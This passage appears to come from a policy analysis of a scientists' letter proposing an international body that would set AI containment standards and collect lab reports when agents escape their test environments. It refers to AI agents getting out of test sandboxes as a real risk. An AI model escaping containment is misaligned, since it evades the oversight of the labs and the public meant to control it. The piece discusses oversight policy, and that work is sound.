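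The body Nichols describes would set standards and collect reports, but it wouldn't license models or decide whether a training run goes ahead, so "regulator" is a strong word for it. The licences and proof of safety that Bengio had requested at the United Nations three weeks earlier would go much further. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also suggested an international board that would regulate testing and the release of models.

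The letter offers to give up only a little autonomy. Researchers would lose the freedom to improvise containment and keep its failures private, but they would still choose what to build. The body would provide far less than the continuous oversight Douglas feared, because its members would learn about most problems after an escape.

The letter would also limit some researchers' autonomy more than others'. Hinton, who no longer works at a frontier lab, and a professor of computer security give up little by asking OpenAI to report its accidents. Bengio would give up more, because LawZero is building its own AI and would presumably have to follow the same standards. The people who run tests at the frontier labs would give up the most, because they would have to write up their failures for outsiders to read.

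Even so, the proposal has an advantage over the 2023 pause letter and the July letter from lab employees, because people can tell whether a lab is complying. They need to establish only whether an agent got out of its test environment and whether the lab reported it. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, the scientists who signed in October have left the containment standards for others to write, although the security researchers among them could start a draft now.
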